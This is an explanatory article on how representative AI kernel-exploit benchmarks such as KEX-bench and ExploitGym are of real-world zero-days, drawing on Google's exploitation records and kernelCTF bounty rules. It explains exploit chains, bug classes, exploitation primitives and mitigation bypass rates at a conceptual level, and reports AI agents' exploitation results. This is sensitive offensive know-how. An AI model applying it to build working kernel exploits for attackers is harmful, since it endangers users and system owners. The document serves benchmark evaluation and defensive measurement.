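# Using records of zero-days exploited in the wild to judge kernel exploit benchmarks for AI

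## Kernel exploits, zero-days and the idea of a reference distribution

A kernel exploit is a program that uses a bug in the core of an operating system to gain privileges its author should not have. Researchers now test whether AI agents can write such programs. The kernel tasks in their benchmarks are mostly known Linux bugs, many from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays bounties for working exploits. Google also publishes records of bugs that attackers used against real targets before a fix existed. Comparing the two collections can show how closely the benchmark bugs resemble those used in real attacks, and so what a benchmark score implies about such attacks.

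### Where a kernel exploit fits in an attack

The kernel is the program that sits between all other software and the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time, operates devices through code called drivers, and enforces the rules on what each program may read or change. An attacker who gets code running on a machine, for instance inside a browser tab, is still bound by those rules, but one who controls the kernel can bypass them. Boris Larin of the security firm Kaspersky, discussing a kernel bug from a 2023 campaign against iPhones, told The Hacker News (2026) that the kernel "governs everything the phone does".

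Most kernel exploits are therefore local, meaning that the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. *SoK*, a paper by Hu, Ding and colleagues that appeared at a security conference in February 2026 and surveys 121 public Linux kernel exploits, assumes an attacker who can run programs as an ordinary user and wants more privileges. On phones and desktop computers, attackers need other bugs to get that far, so they link several exploits into a chain. A common chain starts in the browser's renderer, the process that turns a web page into a picture. Browsers confine the renderer to a sandbox, an environment with very few permissions, so the attacker needs a second bug to escape the sandbox and a third to take over the kernel. GitHub Security Lab describes a demonstration chain on Android that needed the sandbox escape because the kernel exploit could start only with the Chrome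 app's privileges, and the renderer has far fewer.

Google's threat intelligence group found a chain of this kind in real attacks. According to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the chain combined a flaw in Chrome's renderer (publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-5419), a flaw in the software library for Mali graphics chips, and a flaw in the Linux kernel's CPU timers.

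The number of links in an exploit chain varies. Project Zero (2025), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, found a kernel bug that code inside Chrome's Linux sandbox could reach directly, which makes a separate sandbox escape unnecessary. In January 2026, the team published a chain against the Pixel 9 that needs no click from the victim, because the phone decodes incoming audio messages automatically (Project Zero, 2026). The audio decoder also runs in a sandbox, but the team found that this sandbox can access a kernel driver for video hardware. When the team moved the chain to the Pixel 10, the kernel link failed because that phone does not have the driver, and the researchers had to look at another one (Project Zero, 2026). Whatever type of programming error an exploit uses, it works only on devices that have the vulnerable component.

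Some attacks never reach the kernel. Charrier and colleagues describe attackers who used a single bug in a Samsung image library to access all the pictures and videos on a phone. Kernel exploits are only part of what attackers do, so a benchmark of kernel tasks can cover at most that part.

### From bug to privilege

Programmers write the Linux kernel mostly in C, a language that leaves the handling of memory to them, and most kernel exploits begin with a mistake in it. Much of the trouble occurs in the heap, the pool from which the kernel takes pieces of memory and to which it returns them. Six bug classes come up again and again:

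- Use-after-free: the kernel releases a piece of memory but keeps using it through a leftover pointer, that is, a stored address. An attacker who gets other data into the same spot controls what the kernel finds there.
- Double free: the kernel releases the same piece twice. This damages its own records of free memory and can leave two objects sharing one place.
- Out-of-bounds read or write: code goes past the edge of the memory set aside for it. A read exposes neighbouring data and a write damages them.
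- Integer overflow: a calculation produces a number too large for its storage, and the number wraps round to a small one. The harm comes when the kernel then uses it as a size or a position.
- Race condition: two threads work on the same data at once, in an order the programmer did not foresee. One may release an object while the other is still reading it.
- Logic flaw: the code handles memory correctly but applies the wrong rule, such as a missing permission check. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, singled out one iPhone sandbox escape because it relied on logic flaws alone, which attackers seldom do.

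The classes overlap because some describe a cause and others an effect. An integer overflow usually matters because it leads to an out-of-bounds write, and a race often ends in a use-after-free. Tallies therefore depend on how each bug is classified. For example, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies CVE-2022-0185 as an integer overflow, while Hu and colleagues use it as their example of a missing string terminator. Both agree that the result is a write beyond the buffer.

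An attacker who has a kernel bug still has much to do before gaining control, and Hu and colleagues divide this work into three phases. The attacker uses the bug to corrupt memory, turns the corruption into a primitive, and then uses the primitive to reach the goal, usually administrator rights. A primitive is a limited but reliable capability, such as reading kernel memory, writing a chosen value to a chosen address, or deciding which instruction the kernel executes next. Attackers often use one primitive to get another. In the exploit for CVE-2021-22555, which the survey traces from end to end, the attacker turns an out-of-bounds write into a use-after-free, uses that to read kernel addresses, and then uses the addresses to take over the flow of execution. Some logic errors give the attacker a primitive without any memory corruption. For example, Linux can run small user-supplied programs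 (eBPF programs) inside the kernel after a built-in verifier approves them, and a gap in the verifier can provide a primitive directly.

KEX-bench, a benchmark by Jang and colleagues, tests the middle of this path. It has 45 tasks drawn from 40 Linux and Windows bugs, and an agent passes only if it produces a specified primitive; a crash alone doesn't count. Given a description of the bug and its patch, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, caused a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but obtained the primitive in only 14.

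Mitigations are defences that leave the bug in place but make these steps harder. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) loads the kernel at a different address each time it starts, so an attacker usually has to leak an address before doing anything precise. Heap hardening measures make it difficult to predict which objects will be side by side, or check the heap's records for damage. Another mitigation is to restrict user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary process administrator-like powers inside an isolated environment. This restriction keeps the process from using those powers to reach kernel code that it could not otherwise reach.

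Such measures differ in how much they help. Hu and colleagues looked at 68 exploits that depend on arranging objects within one region of the heap. Of these, 66 can get past an option that shuffles the order of free slots, but only 19 can get past one that scatters objects over randomly chosen regions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks, 193 of them in the Linux kernel, directly tests how defences affect AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited the intended bug in 22 kernel tasks with KASLR and the namespace limits off. With the defences on, it still succeeded in 8 of those 22.

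### Zero-days, N-days and "in the wild"

Charrier and colleagues define a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited in the wild before a patch was publicly available. "In the wild" means in real attacks rather than in research, contests or tests. An N-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit after its patch or details become public.

Other definitions of "zero-day" are in use. *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* (Stone, 2021) defines it as a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about, and AI researchers often use the word for any unpatched bug that a model finds, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Below, we follow Charrier and colleagues in using it for a vulnerability that was exploited before a patch was available.

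Even this definition leaves some cases unclear, including several kernel bugs. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes CVE-2022-38181, a bug in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips. A researcher reported it to Google's Android team in July 2022, Arm released a fixed driver in October, and Google found attackers using the bug in November. Android did not include the fix until April 2023. Because Arm had already released a fix, the bug was technically an N-day when Google found the attack, but phone owners had no patch to install, so for them it was effectively a zero-day. Google had earlier counted two similar bugs, CVE-2019-2215 and CVE-2021-1048, as zero-days. Linux developers had already fixed both, but nobody had recognised them as security problems that Android needed to patch. Such delays affect kernel bugs in particular because Android phones run Linux with extra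 drivers from chip makers. The number of kernel zero-days in any list therefore depends partly on how its maintainers classify these cases.

Stone points out that the exploits people describe as used in the wild are only those that somebody detected and then disclosed as used.

### What a reference distribution is

Whether a benchmark's tasks resemble real attacks depends on which attacks and which features are compared. A reference distribution is the mix of real cases against which a researcher compares the mix of tasks. To build one, the researcher chooses a population, such as kernel zero-days that attackers used against phones between 2021 and 2025, and one or more features, such as bug class and component (the part of the kernel that holds the bug). The researcher then works out what share of the population has each value of each feature. Representativeness is how closely the task set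 matches that population on those features.

A hypothetical example shows why the features need to be named. It has a population of ten zero-days and a benchmark of ten bugs, with each bug sorted once by class and once by component.

| | Population | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 6 | 6 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 4 | 4 |
| Graphics driver | 7 | 0 |
| Network subsystem | 3 | 10 |

The two columns match exactly by bug class but poorly by component, where seven of the ten tasks would have to be replaced for them to agree. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is 0 for bug class and 0.7 for component. Someone who published only the upper half of the table could call the benchmark representative and still report only correct numbers. Such an imbalance is plausible, since 12 of the 20 Linux bugs that Jang and colleagues list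 are in two networking subsystems and none are in a hardware driver.

Matching each feature separately may still not be enough. If a population consists of five use-after-frees in drivers and five out-of-bounds writes in network code, a task set of five use-after-frees in network code and five out-of-bounds writes in drivers would match it on bug class and on component, but share none of its combinations of the two.

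The population needs just as much care. Hu and colleagues left out exploits by governments and criminals, which are not available for public study, and argued that this does no harm because friendly researchers have already revealed many of the methods such attackers commonly use. That argument is fair for a list of methods, which was their subject, but not for frequencies, because both groups can use a technique that is common in only one of them. The unit of counting also matters. Their 121 exploits concern 102 vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* describes a set of attack tools with 23 exploits in five chains, which could enter a dataset as one case, five or 23.

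### Skill and coverage

People read two different things from a benchmark score, and only one of them requires a representative task set.

One use of a kernel exploit benchmark is to test whether an agent has a skill. Wang and colleagues treat success on kernel tasks as an "especially important signal of advanced exploitation capability" because the tasks are hard. All processes share the kernel's heap, which makes its layout hard to predict. Many bugs depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control, each kernel build behaves differently, and a crash gives the attacker little information. An agent that succeeds despite these obstacles has shown that skill, even if no one has ever used a similar bug in a real attack. Better reasons to doubt the result include the possibility that the agent remembered a published solution. Jang and colleagues concede that write-ups of their bugs may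 be in the models' training data.

The other is coverage, the share of what attackers do that the agent could also do. It depends on the mix of bugs in the population. If *p* is the share of the population that falls in a category and *s* is the agent's success rate there, coverage is the sum of *p* × *s* over all categories. Suppose an agent solves eight of the ten network tasks in the example above, for a score of 80%. Network bugs are only 30% of the population, so they contribute 24 percentage points to coverage, and the tasks provide no evidence about the 70% in graphics drivers. Coverage could be anything from 24% to 94%, even if the network tasks are a perfect sample of network bugs. Adding more network tasks would make the 24-point estimate more precise but would not narrow the range.

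What should count as a success also depends on the question. ExploitGym credits an agent only when it exploits the bug supplied in the task, which allows a clean comparison of skill. Across all its domains, GPT-5.5 succeeded by this standard 120 times and broke into another 90 targets another way, often through a neighbouring bug that was easier to exploit. A real attacker would be content with either. Wang and colleagues also note that the benchmark doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android, so there are no success rates for those systems to include in the sum.

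## What Google's records of exploited zero-days contain

Google has published three kinds of record on zero-days exploited in the wild: a tracking sheet with a row for each vulnerability, root-cause analyses (RCAs) of individual cases, and yearly reviews with totals and trends. The first four reviews summarise the sheet, and the RCAs add detail to some of its rows. Different teams have kept these records under different rules, and only the reviews are still current.

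### The tracking sheet

Project Zero released the sheet in May 2019. The team collects cases from public sources and links to outside analyses and attributions without endorsing them. At the time, Project Zero calculated that a new exploit was discovered every 17 days on average, although many were discovered together because they were part of the same chain. Detailed public analyses existed for 86% of the listed bugs.

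The rules are on the opening tab of Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"*. A case qualifies if someone detected the vulnerability in real attacks on users at a time when neither the public nor the vendor knew of it. Six notes narrow or widen this definition:

- Targets: the sheet generally covers products that Project Zero has studied or soon will. The team cites CVE-2017-12824 as an exploited bug that falls outside. The Windows, Linux and Apple kernels all fall inside, so this limit should cost a kernel comparison little.
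- Support: Project Zero leaves out exploits for software that had officially reached the end of its life by the time of discovery. One example is ExplodingCan, which surfaced in 2017 and attacks the web server in Windows Server 2003. Old versions that still receive patches do count. Of the 11 Microsoft zero-days in the sheet for 2019, Stone (2020) found only four that attackers were known to have used against the latest Windows release.
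- Disclosure: the sheet omits bugs that attackers took up in the gap between public disclosure and a patch, such as CVE-2018-8440. Those attackers start from published information about the bug, as agents do in KEX-bench, so the rule removes the cases closest to that benchmark's starting point.
- Leaks: the sheet includes some exploits that nobody caught in an attack, if they leaked or surfaced in a form that makes earlier use very likely. Project Zero names the leaks from the Equation Group, a hacking group, and from Hacking Team, a spyware company. These cases show what such developers had built, but the evidence of use is indirect.
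- Dates: Project Zero enters a discovery date only when the reporter gives an exact one. It treats "late April" as no date at all, so any calculation of the time from discovery to patch covers only part of the list.
- Start: the data begin on 15 July 2014, the day Google announced Project Zero. To compare 2014 with full years, Stone doubled its count.

Whether a bug enters the sheet often depends on whether the vendor says it was exploited. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone doubted that attackers had ever used CVE-2020-6820, a Firefox bug, because neither Stone nor Mozilla's engineers knew of a way to trigger it without shutting down the process. It stayed on the sheet because the advisory marked it as exploited. Also in 2020, Microsoft labelled an Internet Explorer bug, CVE-2020-0968, as exploited and withdrew the label a day later.

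Vendors have also changed how much they disclose. Apple began labeling exploited bugs in November 2020, and Google's Android team followed in January 2021. Anonymous reporters supplied 12 of the Apple and Android zero-days in the 2021 list, and Stone thought these would have been missing without the labels. A jump in recorded Apple and Android cases around that time is therefore partly due to the labeling.

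Each row gives the bug's CVE number, the vendor and product, its general type, the dates it was discovered and patched where known, the reporter, and links to outside analyses. In July 2020, Project Zero added a column that links to its own root cause analyses (RCAs). A user has to follow the links to find the exploitation method.

A copy of the spreadsheet's opening tab saved in July 2024 still gives 20 April 2023 as the date of the last update. Google used the spreadsheet for its review of 2022, so it should list every case Google accepted up to the end of that year. It probably contains few later cases.

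### The root-cause analyses

Project Zero began systematic work on RCAs in the last quarter of 2019 and published the first batch on 27 July 2020. Stone explained that the aim was to establish the facts of each case and then use them to suggest defences. The team later moved the analyses from its blog to a public code repository, where, according to Project Zero, outsiders can submit new analyses or correct existing ones. Project Zero's *How to Contribute* requires a review of every change, including those by team members. Because the analyses can change after publication, a study that uses them should note which version it used.

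All the analyses follow a template. CVE North Stars' *Google Project Zero Root Cause Analysis Template* has a copy from 29 January 2021, with the following fields:

| Template fields | What the analyst enters | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number and title, author, product, reporters | Identity of the case; the title often names the component and the kind of error | Bug |
| Disclosure or patch date, advisory, affected versions, first patched version | When the vendor fixed the bug and in which releases | Bug |
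| Bug report, patch, bug-introducing change | Links to the history of the code | Bug |
| Proof of concept | A program that triggers the bug | Bug |
| Exploit sample; access to the exploit sample | A link to the attackers' exploit, and whether the analyst had it | Exploit |
| Bug class, vulnerability details | The kind of error, how to trigger it and what it allows | Bug |
| Whether the exploit method is known; exploit method | How the attackers turned the bug into something useful, and whether the technique was already known | Exploit |
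| How the analyst would have found the bug; context | A guess at the method of discovery, such as reading code or automated testing; related bugs | Bug |
| Areas for variant analysis, found variants | Where similar bugs may exist, and any that the analyst found | Bug |
| Structural improvements, detection methods | Ways to remove the bug class or hinder its exploitation, and ways to catch a similar attack | Both |
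| Other references | Further links | Either |

Four fields describe the exploit itself: the sample, the analyst's access to it, the method, and whether the method was known. The access field matters most for comparing techniques, because an analyst without the sample can usually work out the bug from the patch but can only guess what the attackers did with it. Only 5 of the 58 zero-days in the review of 2021 had a public exploit sample, and Stone wrote that the review could therefore analyse only the vulnerabilities, not the methods. Project Zero sometimes has samples that are not public, so a larger share of the RCAs may draw on one. However, CVE-2019-2215, the first Android zero-day on the sheet, has an RCA even though it was discovered through documents rather than a captured exploit.

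The vulnerability details are also useful because they cover what the bug allows, which is close to the primitive an agent must produce in KEX-bench. An analyst can often determine what a bug allows without the attackers' code.

The template has no fixed vocabulary for bug classes. The titles of the published analyses use overlapping names for similar errors, including "buffer overflow", "heap buffer overflow", "out of bounds write" and "OOB", and a few give only "elevation of privilege", which is an effect rather than a bug class. The fields have also changed. In Project Zero's *0days in the wild*, the analysis of a 2019 Firefox bug has a field for patch analysis that is absent from the January 2021 template, so an analysis may lack a field because the analyst was never given it to fill in.

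The list of analyses that Stone (2020) started had 70 entries by November 2025. This count is provisional because it comes from a copy on a mirror site, not Project Zero's own page. The table below groups the entries by the year in their CVE numbers and compares each year's count with the total Google first published for that year.

| Year | RCAs | Google's first total | RCAs as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
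| 2019 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 2020 | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| 2021 | 19 | 58 | 33% |
| 2022 | 16 | 41 | 39% |
| 2023 | 10 | 97 | 10% |
| 2024 | 1 | 75 | 1% |

The shares are approximate because the year in a CVE number is not always the year someone detected the attack. One Mali graphics driver bug has two numbers, CVE-2021-39793 and CVE-2022-22706. It is counted under 2022 here because Google listed it among that year's zero-days.

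One analysis can also cover more than one bug. In the announcement, Stone counted eight analyses for 2019 but linked only seven, possibly because the page on an Internet Explorer bug, CVE-2019-1367, also covers the closely related CVE-2019-1429. The list now has eight entries for that year because a second Firefox bug, CVE-2019-17026, was added later.

Stone said in a conference talk that Project Zero had performed a root cause analysis of each of the 24 zero-days from 2020. Only 16 of the published analyses have 2020 CVE numbers. Some of the difference may arise because one page can cover several zero-days, or because the year in a CVE number can differ from the year in which the zero-day was counted, but some analyses were probably never published.

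The published cases are also not a random sample, because the analysts took those that were recent or already familiar to them. The first batch contained five of the six zero-days detected after Stone joined the team in August 2019, two iPhone bugs that Project Zero had reported to Apple together with another Google team, and a Firefox bug that Project Zero had found independently. This selection is sensible if the aim is to improve defences, but bugs found by Google are likely to be overrepresented.

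The project has slowed almost to a stop. Its newest entry covers CVE-2024-44068, a bug in a Samsung device driver that Dark Reading's *Samsung Zero-Day Vuln Under Active Exploit, Google Warns* (2024) reported on 22 October 2024. An index of code projects that checked the repository, Project Zero's *0-days Exploited In-The-Wild* (2021), in January 2025 lists its last change as 28 October 2024. The copy of the list from November 2025 has nothing newer. In effect, the RCAs cover 2019 to 2023, with thin coverage of 2023.

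### The yearly reviews

Project Zero wrote the reviews of 2019, 2020 and 2021. In July 2023, the work moved to Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG), which tracks attackers and the tools they use. Google said the move would put vulnerability analysis, detection and the tracking of attackers in one team. TAG still used the tracking sheet for its review of 2022.

A larger change came a year later, in the review of 2023, *We're All in this Together*. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024) merged TAG's records with those of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, and removed duplicates. They warned that the totals would differ from those in earlier reviews. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which combines TAG and Mandiant's analysts, produced the reviews of 2024 and 2025.

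The definition of a zero-day changed when the publisher did. The sheet excludes bugs that were already known, whereas Charrier and colleagues, in the review of 2025, count any bug exploited before a patch was public. Scoop's *Enterprise Security In The Crosshairs* reports almost the same definition for the review of 2024. The sheet omits CVE-2018-8440, which would count under GTIG's definition because no patch was public when it was exploited.

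GTIG also covers more products than the sheet. It draws on its own research and on outside reports that it considers reliable, and it does not limit its count to Project Zero's research targets. Of the 90 zero-days in its review of 2025, 43 were in products for businesses, and about half of those were in security and networking products such as firewalls. Business products make up a smaller share of the sheet, though it includes zero-days from 2022 in a Sophos firewall and Atlassian's Confluence.

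The following table shows how the totals have changed. The "Sheet" column has the figure from the original review of each year, which used the tracking sheet. The next column has that year's figure from a later review in the same series.

| Year | Sheet | Sheet, revised | TAG and Mandiant, March 2024 | GTIG, April 2025 | GTIG, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | | 33 | | |
| 2020 | 24 | 25 | 34 | | |
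| 2021 | 58 | 69 | 106 | | |
| 2022 | 41 | | 62 | 63 | |
| 2023 | | | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | | | | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | | | | | 90 |

Stone gave 22 for 2014 (double the count for half the year), 28 for 2015, 25 for 2016, 22 for 2017 and 12 for 2018. In the March 2024 column, 33 and 34 are each the sum of the two parts of a bar in a chart. The April 2025 figures come from Paganini (2025), *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*.

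Some of these revisions are routine. Investigators keep discovering old attacks, so a year's total tends to rise after its review appears, usually by one to three cases. The 2021 total rose much more, from 58 to 69, so any share calculated from that year's original review is based on about five-sixths of the cases Google later accepted.

Wider coverage of business products cannot explain all of the increase from 69 to 106, because Stone and colleagues classed only 25 of the 106 zero-days as affecting business products. The other 81 are in phones, operating systems, browsers and other end-user software, 12 more than the sheet's total for all products. The merger with Mandiant must therefore have added end-user cases missing from the sheet, because of the new definition, Mandiant's own investigations or both.

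GTIG has probably revised its 2021 total again since, to below 106. Charrier and colleagues call the 100 zero-days of 2023 a record and put the yearly totals of the last five years between 60 and 100. A total of 106 for 2021 would contradict both statements.

Even within GTIG's series, a higher count of bugs doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Zero-days in mobile systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the increase partly to chains that needed three or more bugs, and partly to researchers recovering whole chains where they had previously found only part of one.

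Google has not yet reviewed the whole of 2026, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that GTIG counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Those totals include N-days, so they do not belong in the table above. The zero-days among them rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. The 2025 average is consistent with the review's total of 90.

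That would make about 88 zero-days by the end of August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Much of the increase came in August, which had 22 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged between nine and ten. GTIG suggests that most of the growth in overall exploitation comes from N-days, possibly because attackers use AI tools to work out exploits from patches and published details. If so, the tracking sheet's definition excludes the fastest-growing part of real exploitation.

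### Which record suits which comparison

For comparisons by component or bug class, the tracking sheet is the best starting point for cases up to the end of 2022. It lists every case, so other researchers can repeat the count. Google wrote in its review of 2022 that it wanted its conclusions to be "peer-reviewable". Researchers then have to take the features from the RCAs and the other linked analyses. Using the 70 RCAs alone would take less work, but the results would describe only the cases selected for an RCA.

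Only root cause analyses (RCAs) and outside analyses of captured exploits describe exploitation methods. A careful comparison would separate cases in which the analyst had the exploit sample from those in which the analyst reconstructed the method without it.

GTIG's reviews have by far the widest coverage of the years since 2023, but they sort cases by product, not by kernel component. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 31 zero-days in 2024 and 33 in 2023. These figures are at best upper limits for kernel bugs, because an operating system includes much more than its kernel. CVE-2025-48543, for example, is in the Android Runtime, which prepares apps to run and is not part of the kernel. The review of 2025 gives CVE numbers for only some of its 90 cases, so classifying them all by component requires rebuilding the list from vendors' advisories.

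Joining the sheet to the later reviews to make one series from 2014 to 2025 would be misleading. Going from the sheet's 41 for 2022 to the merged count of 97 for 2023 gives a rise of 137%, but the merged count alone rises from 62 to 97, or 56%.

In the four years for which both counts exist, the merged total is between 1.4 and 1.7 times the latest figure from the sheet, so a fixed conversion factor doesn't solve the problem either. For totals alone, it is better to take 2019 to 2022 from the March 2024 report and 2023 to 2025 from the review of 2025. The two sources differ by only three cases for 2023, the year they share. The figure for 2021 remains doubtful.

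A reference distribution depends on shares, which are more sensitive to scope than the totals are. Operating systems make up less than half of all the zero-days in the review of 2025 but more than four-fifths of the 47 in end-user products. Anyone who combines the records therefore has to apply the same inclusion rules to every case before calculating shares. Rescaling the totals would not correct the share of kernel bugs, because Google has not published how many of the cases added in the merger were in a kernel.

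## How bounty rules shape the kernel tasks given to AI agents

The benchmarks in this comparison draw heavily on kernelCTF, Google's bounty programme. Researchers pick the bugs, but they know in advance what Google will pay for. A bug outside the rules earns nothing, however useful it would be to an attacker.

### Three targets and a flag

In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove they broke into a system by retrieving a secret string, the flag. KernelCTF is a continuous contest of this kind. Google boots a particular kernel build in a virtual machine and runs the player's exploit there as an ordinary user inside a sandbox. Only an administrator outside the sandbox can read the flag, so the exploit has to take control of the virtual machine's kernel. Players may not attack Google's host computer. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes the task from a hobby player's perspective.

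This starting position already rules out some serious bugs. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports one that an AI system built by the security company XBOW found in code originally meant for IBM mainframes. To use it, an attacker needs network-administration powers over the whole system, which a kernelCTF player doesn't start with. The bug still matters to people who run cloud servers, because many privileged containers have those powers.

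Google's rules set three targets, which differ partly in two kernel features, io_uring and nftables. The io_uring interface lets programs queue many input and output operations at once, and nftables filters network packets.

| Target | Kernel build | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | The latest long-term support release; Google moves to a newer version every two to four weeks on average | io_uring off; nftables off from version 6.6 |
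| Mitigation | An older release with Google's experimental defences; Google updates it far less often | The exploit must clearly bypass those defences and work in at least 70% of runs |
| COS | The kernel of Container-Optimized OS, which Google uses in its cloud container service | io_uring and nftables on; half pay for exploits that use io_uring or user namespaces |

An exploit against the LTS target earns a base reward of $21,337. Google adds $10,000 if the exploit works in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it doesn't need user namespaces, and $20,000 if nobody had patched or disclosed the bug. The full COS payment is $21,000. A separate category pays for new exploitation techniques, which players can demonstrate on a bug that someone else has already exploited.

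This version of the rules dates from when the LTS target ran kernel 6.1 and Google was about to move it to 6.6. The builds have changed since then. Anand attacked kernel 6.12.96 in 2026, and *Dirty Ptrace*, a page of notes on kernel exploits, mentions an exploit that beat a mitigation target based on 6.6.

The payments seem to have stayed the same. gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*, reports that Google paid researchers at Seoul National University $92,337 for an exploit of a bug called Bad Epoll. Schaumann's *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (2026) reproduces an account by Jaeyoung Chung, who wrote the exploit for one LTS build and one COS build. Under the older rules, an LTS exploit with all three bonuses earns $71,337 and a full COS payment adds $21,000, which equals the reported $92,337. It is less certain that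 io_uring and nftables are still disabled on the newer LTS builds.

### What the payments favour

A player's reward depends most on whether the exploit uses user namespaces, which let an ordinary process reach extra kernel code. Avoiding them nearly doubles the LTS base reward and doubles the COS payment.

Hexacon's *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025) presents an exploit for an undisclosed bug in the network scheduler, the code that decides when packets leave the machine. The exploit beat all three targets and earned about $82,000, while Bad Epoll earned $10,000 more for beating only two. Configuring the scheduler takes privileges that an ordinary user can normally get only in a user namespace, so the scheduler exploit probably missed the LTS bonus and earned half the usual reward on COS. Still, $82,000 is a good reward, and players have kept submitting bugs of this kind.

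Speed also matters because only the first submission against each LTS version earns the reward. Anand captured a flag with a bug that already had a public fix, but an earlier entry had taken the slot for that version. *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0* describes a similar near miss on COS. The contest therefore favours bugs that players can exploit within weeks, and parts of the kernel they already know.

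Players also learn from each other where to look. *OtterRoot* describes how, in March 2024, a researcher at the security firm OtterSec watched new fixes in parts of the kernel known for exploitable bugs. One fix in the packet-filtering code led to a working exploit against the LTS target. The player behind *Patch-Gapping* reads earlier entries to see which subsystems produce the most bugs. Each success draws more people to the same code, so a component can dominate the entries partly because it dominated earlier ones.

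Google's rule on duplicates slightly offsets this. Except in the novel-technique category, each vulnerability earns a reward only once per target, and Google counts vulnerabilities fixed by the same patch as one. A single bug can yield a flag on each of the three targets, so a list of distinct kernelCTF bugs is less repetitive than a list of flags.

Google labels a kernelCTF bug a "0-day" if, at the time of submission, mainline has no fix and nobody has disclosed the bug in any form, including through an automated crash report. The bug need not have been used in an attack, so most of these bugs are not zero-days in the sense used here. Bugs in Google's records of real attacks are usually public by the time they appear there, so most of them could enter kernelCTF only as known bugs.

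Google's bounty programme accepts exploits for known bugs. KAIST's *One shot, Triple kill* describes the first entry to beat every target with a single vulnerability, and that entry used a bug that was already public. Google keeps the mitigation target on an old kernel so that more known bugs still work there. For that target, it accepts only exploits that one of its experimental defences should have stopped. If the defences cover use-after-free but not buffer overflows, an exploit based on an overflow doesn't qualify. The target therefore favours the bug classes that the defences address.

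The reliability thresholds favor bugs that an exploit can trigger repeatedly without crashing the machine. Race conditions take more work to exploit that reliably, but the thresholds do not exclude them. Bad Epoll can be triggered only during a window of about six machine instructions, yet Chung's exploit works 99% of the time on the LTS build and 98% on COS. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may accept a much lower success rate than Google does.

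The bounty rules make KASLR, which randomizes the kernel's location in memory, less of an obstacle than it would be on a real target. If an exploit cannot find the kernel's address, Google can supply it. The player loses the reliability bonus but can still collect the base reward, so a successful entry does not always include an address leak.

Google pays only after the player has published the exploit, and it waits at least 30 days after the vulnerability is disclosed before it starts processing an entry. The write-up has to explain the steps of the exploit and, where possible, name the affected component and the cause of the bug. People who want to use an exploit quietly, or sell it to someone who will, have no reason to enter. The rules give benchmark builders a convenient public collection of documented bugs, each with a working exploit. Language models can also be trained on this collection,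 so memorised solutions are a recurring worry.

Hardware limits the collection too. The targets run in virtual machines with a kernel configuration meant for servers, so they lack the graphics chip that a phone's driver needs. Some Linux bugs can't be exploited on phones because they are in modules that Android never loads. Chung estimates that only about ten of the roughly 130 vulnerabilities exploited on kernelCTF are candidates for taking over an Android device.

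Researchers can report phone bugs to a Google programme for Android and Google devices, which is separate from kernelCTF. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google raised the programme's top reward to $1.5 million and now focuses on components it maintains, not on the Linux kernel as a whole. Benchmarks that take their kernel bugs from kernelCTF miss the bugs reported to that programme.

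### From io_uring to nftables and traffic control

KernelCTF grew out of kCTF, an earlier programme that covered Google's container service and the kernel beneath it. Google raised the maximum payment from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 in August 2022. In 2023, Google reviewed 42 kernel exploit submissions and reported that 60% of submissions in the past year had exploited io_uring. The programme had paid $1.8 million since it began, about $1 million of it for io_uring. Every submission that bypassed Google's experimental defences used an io_uring bug.

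Google concluded that io_uring was safe only for trusted components and restricted it in its own products. It launched kernelCTF in the same announcement. kernelCTF disabled io_uring on its LTS target and paid half the usual reward for io_uring exploits on COS, so players had much less reason to work on it.

Many bug hunters moved to nftables. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024) counts nearly 40 kernelCTF flags from nftables bugs, though the number of separate bugs must be lower. The talk covers a bug that the maintainers had fixed in mainline but missed in the stable releases for more than eight months, even though many people were already searching that code. Google then changed its rules to disable nftables on the LTS target from version 6.6.

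Traffic control, the part of the network code that contains the packet scheduler, became another favourite target. *Patch-Gapping* mentions that many recent bugs had come from there. In February 2025, *from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF* analysed three traffic-control bugs, one of them a variant of another. The $82,000 exploit also targeted traffic control.

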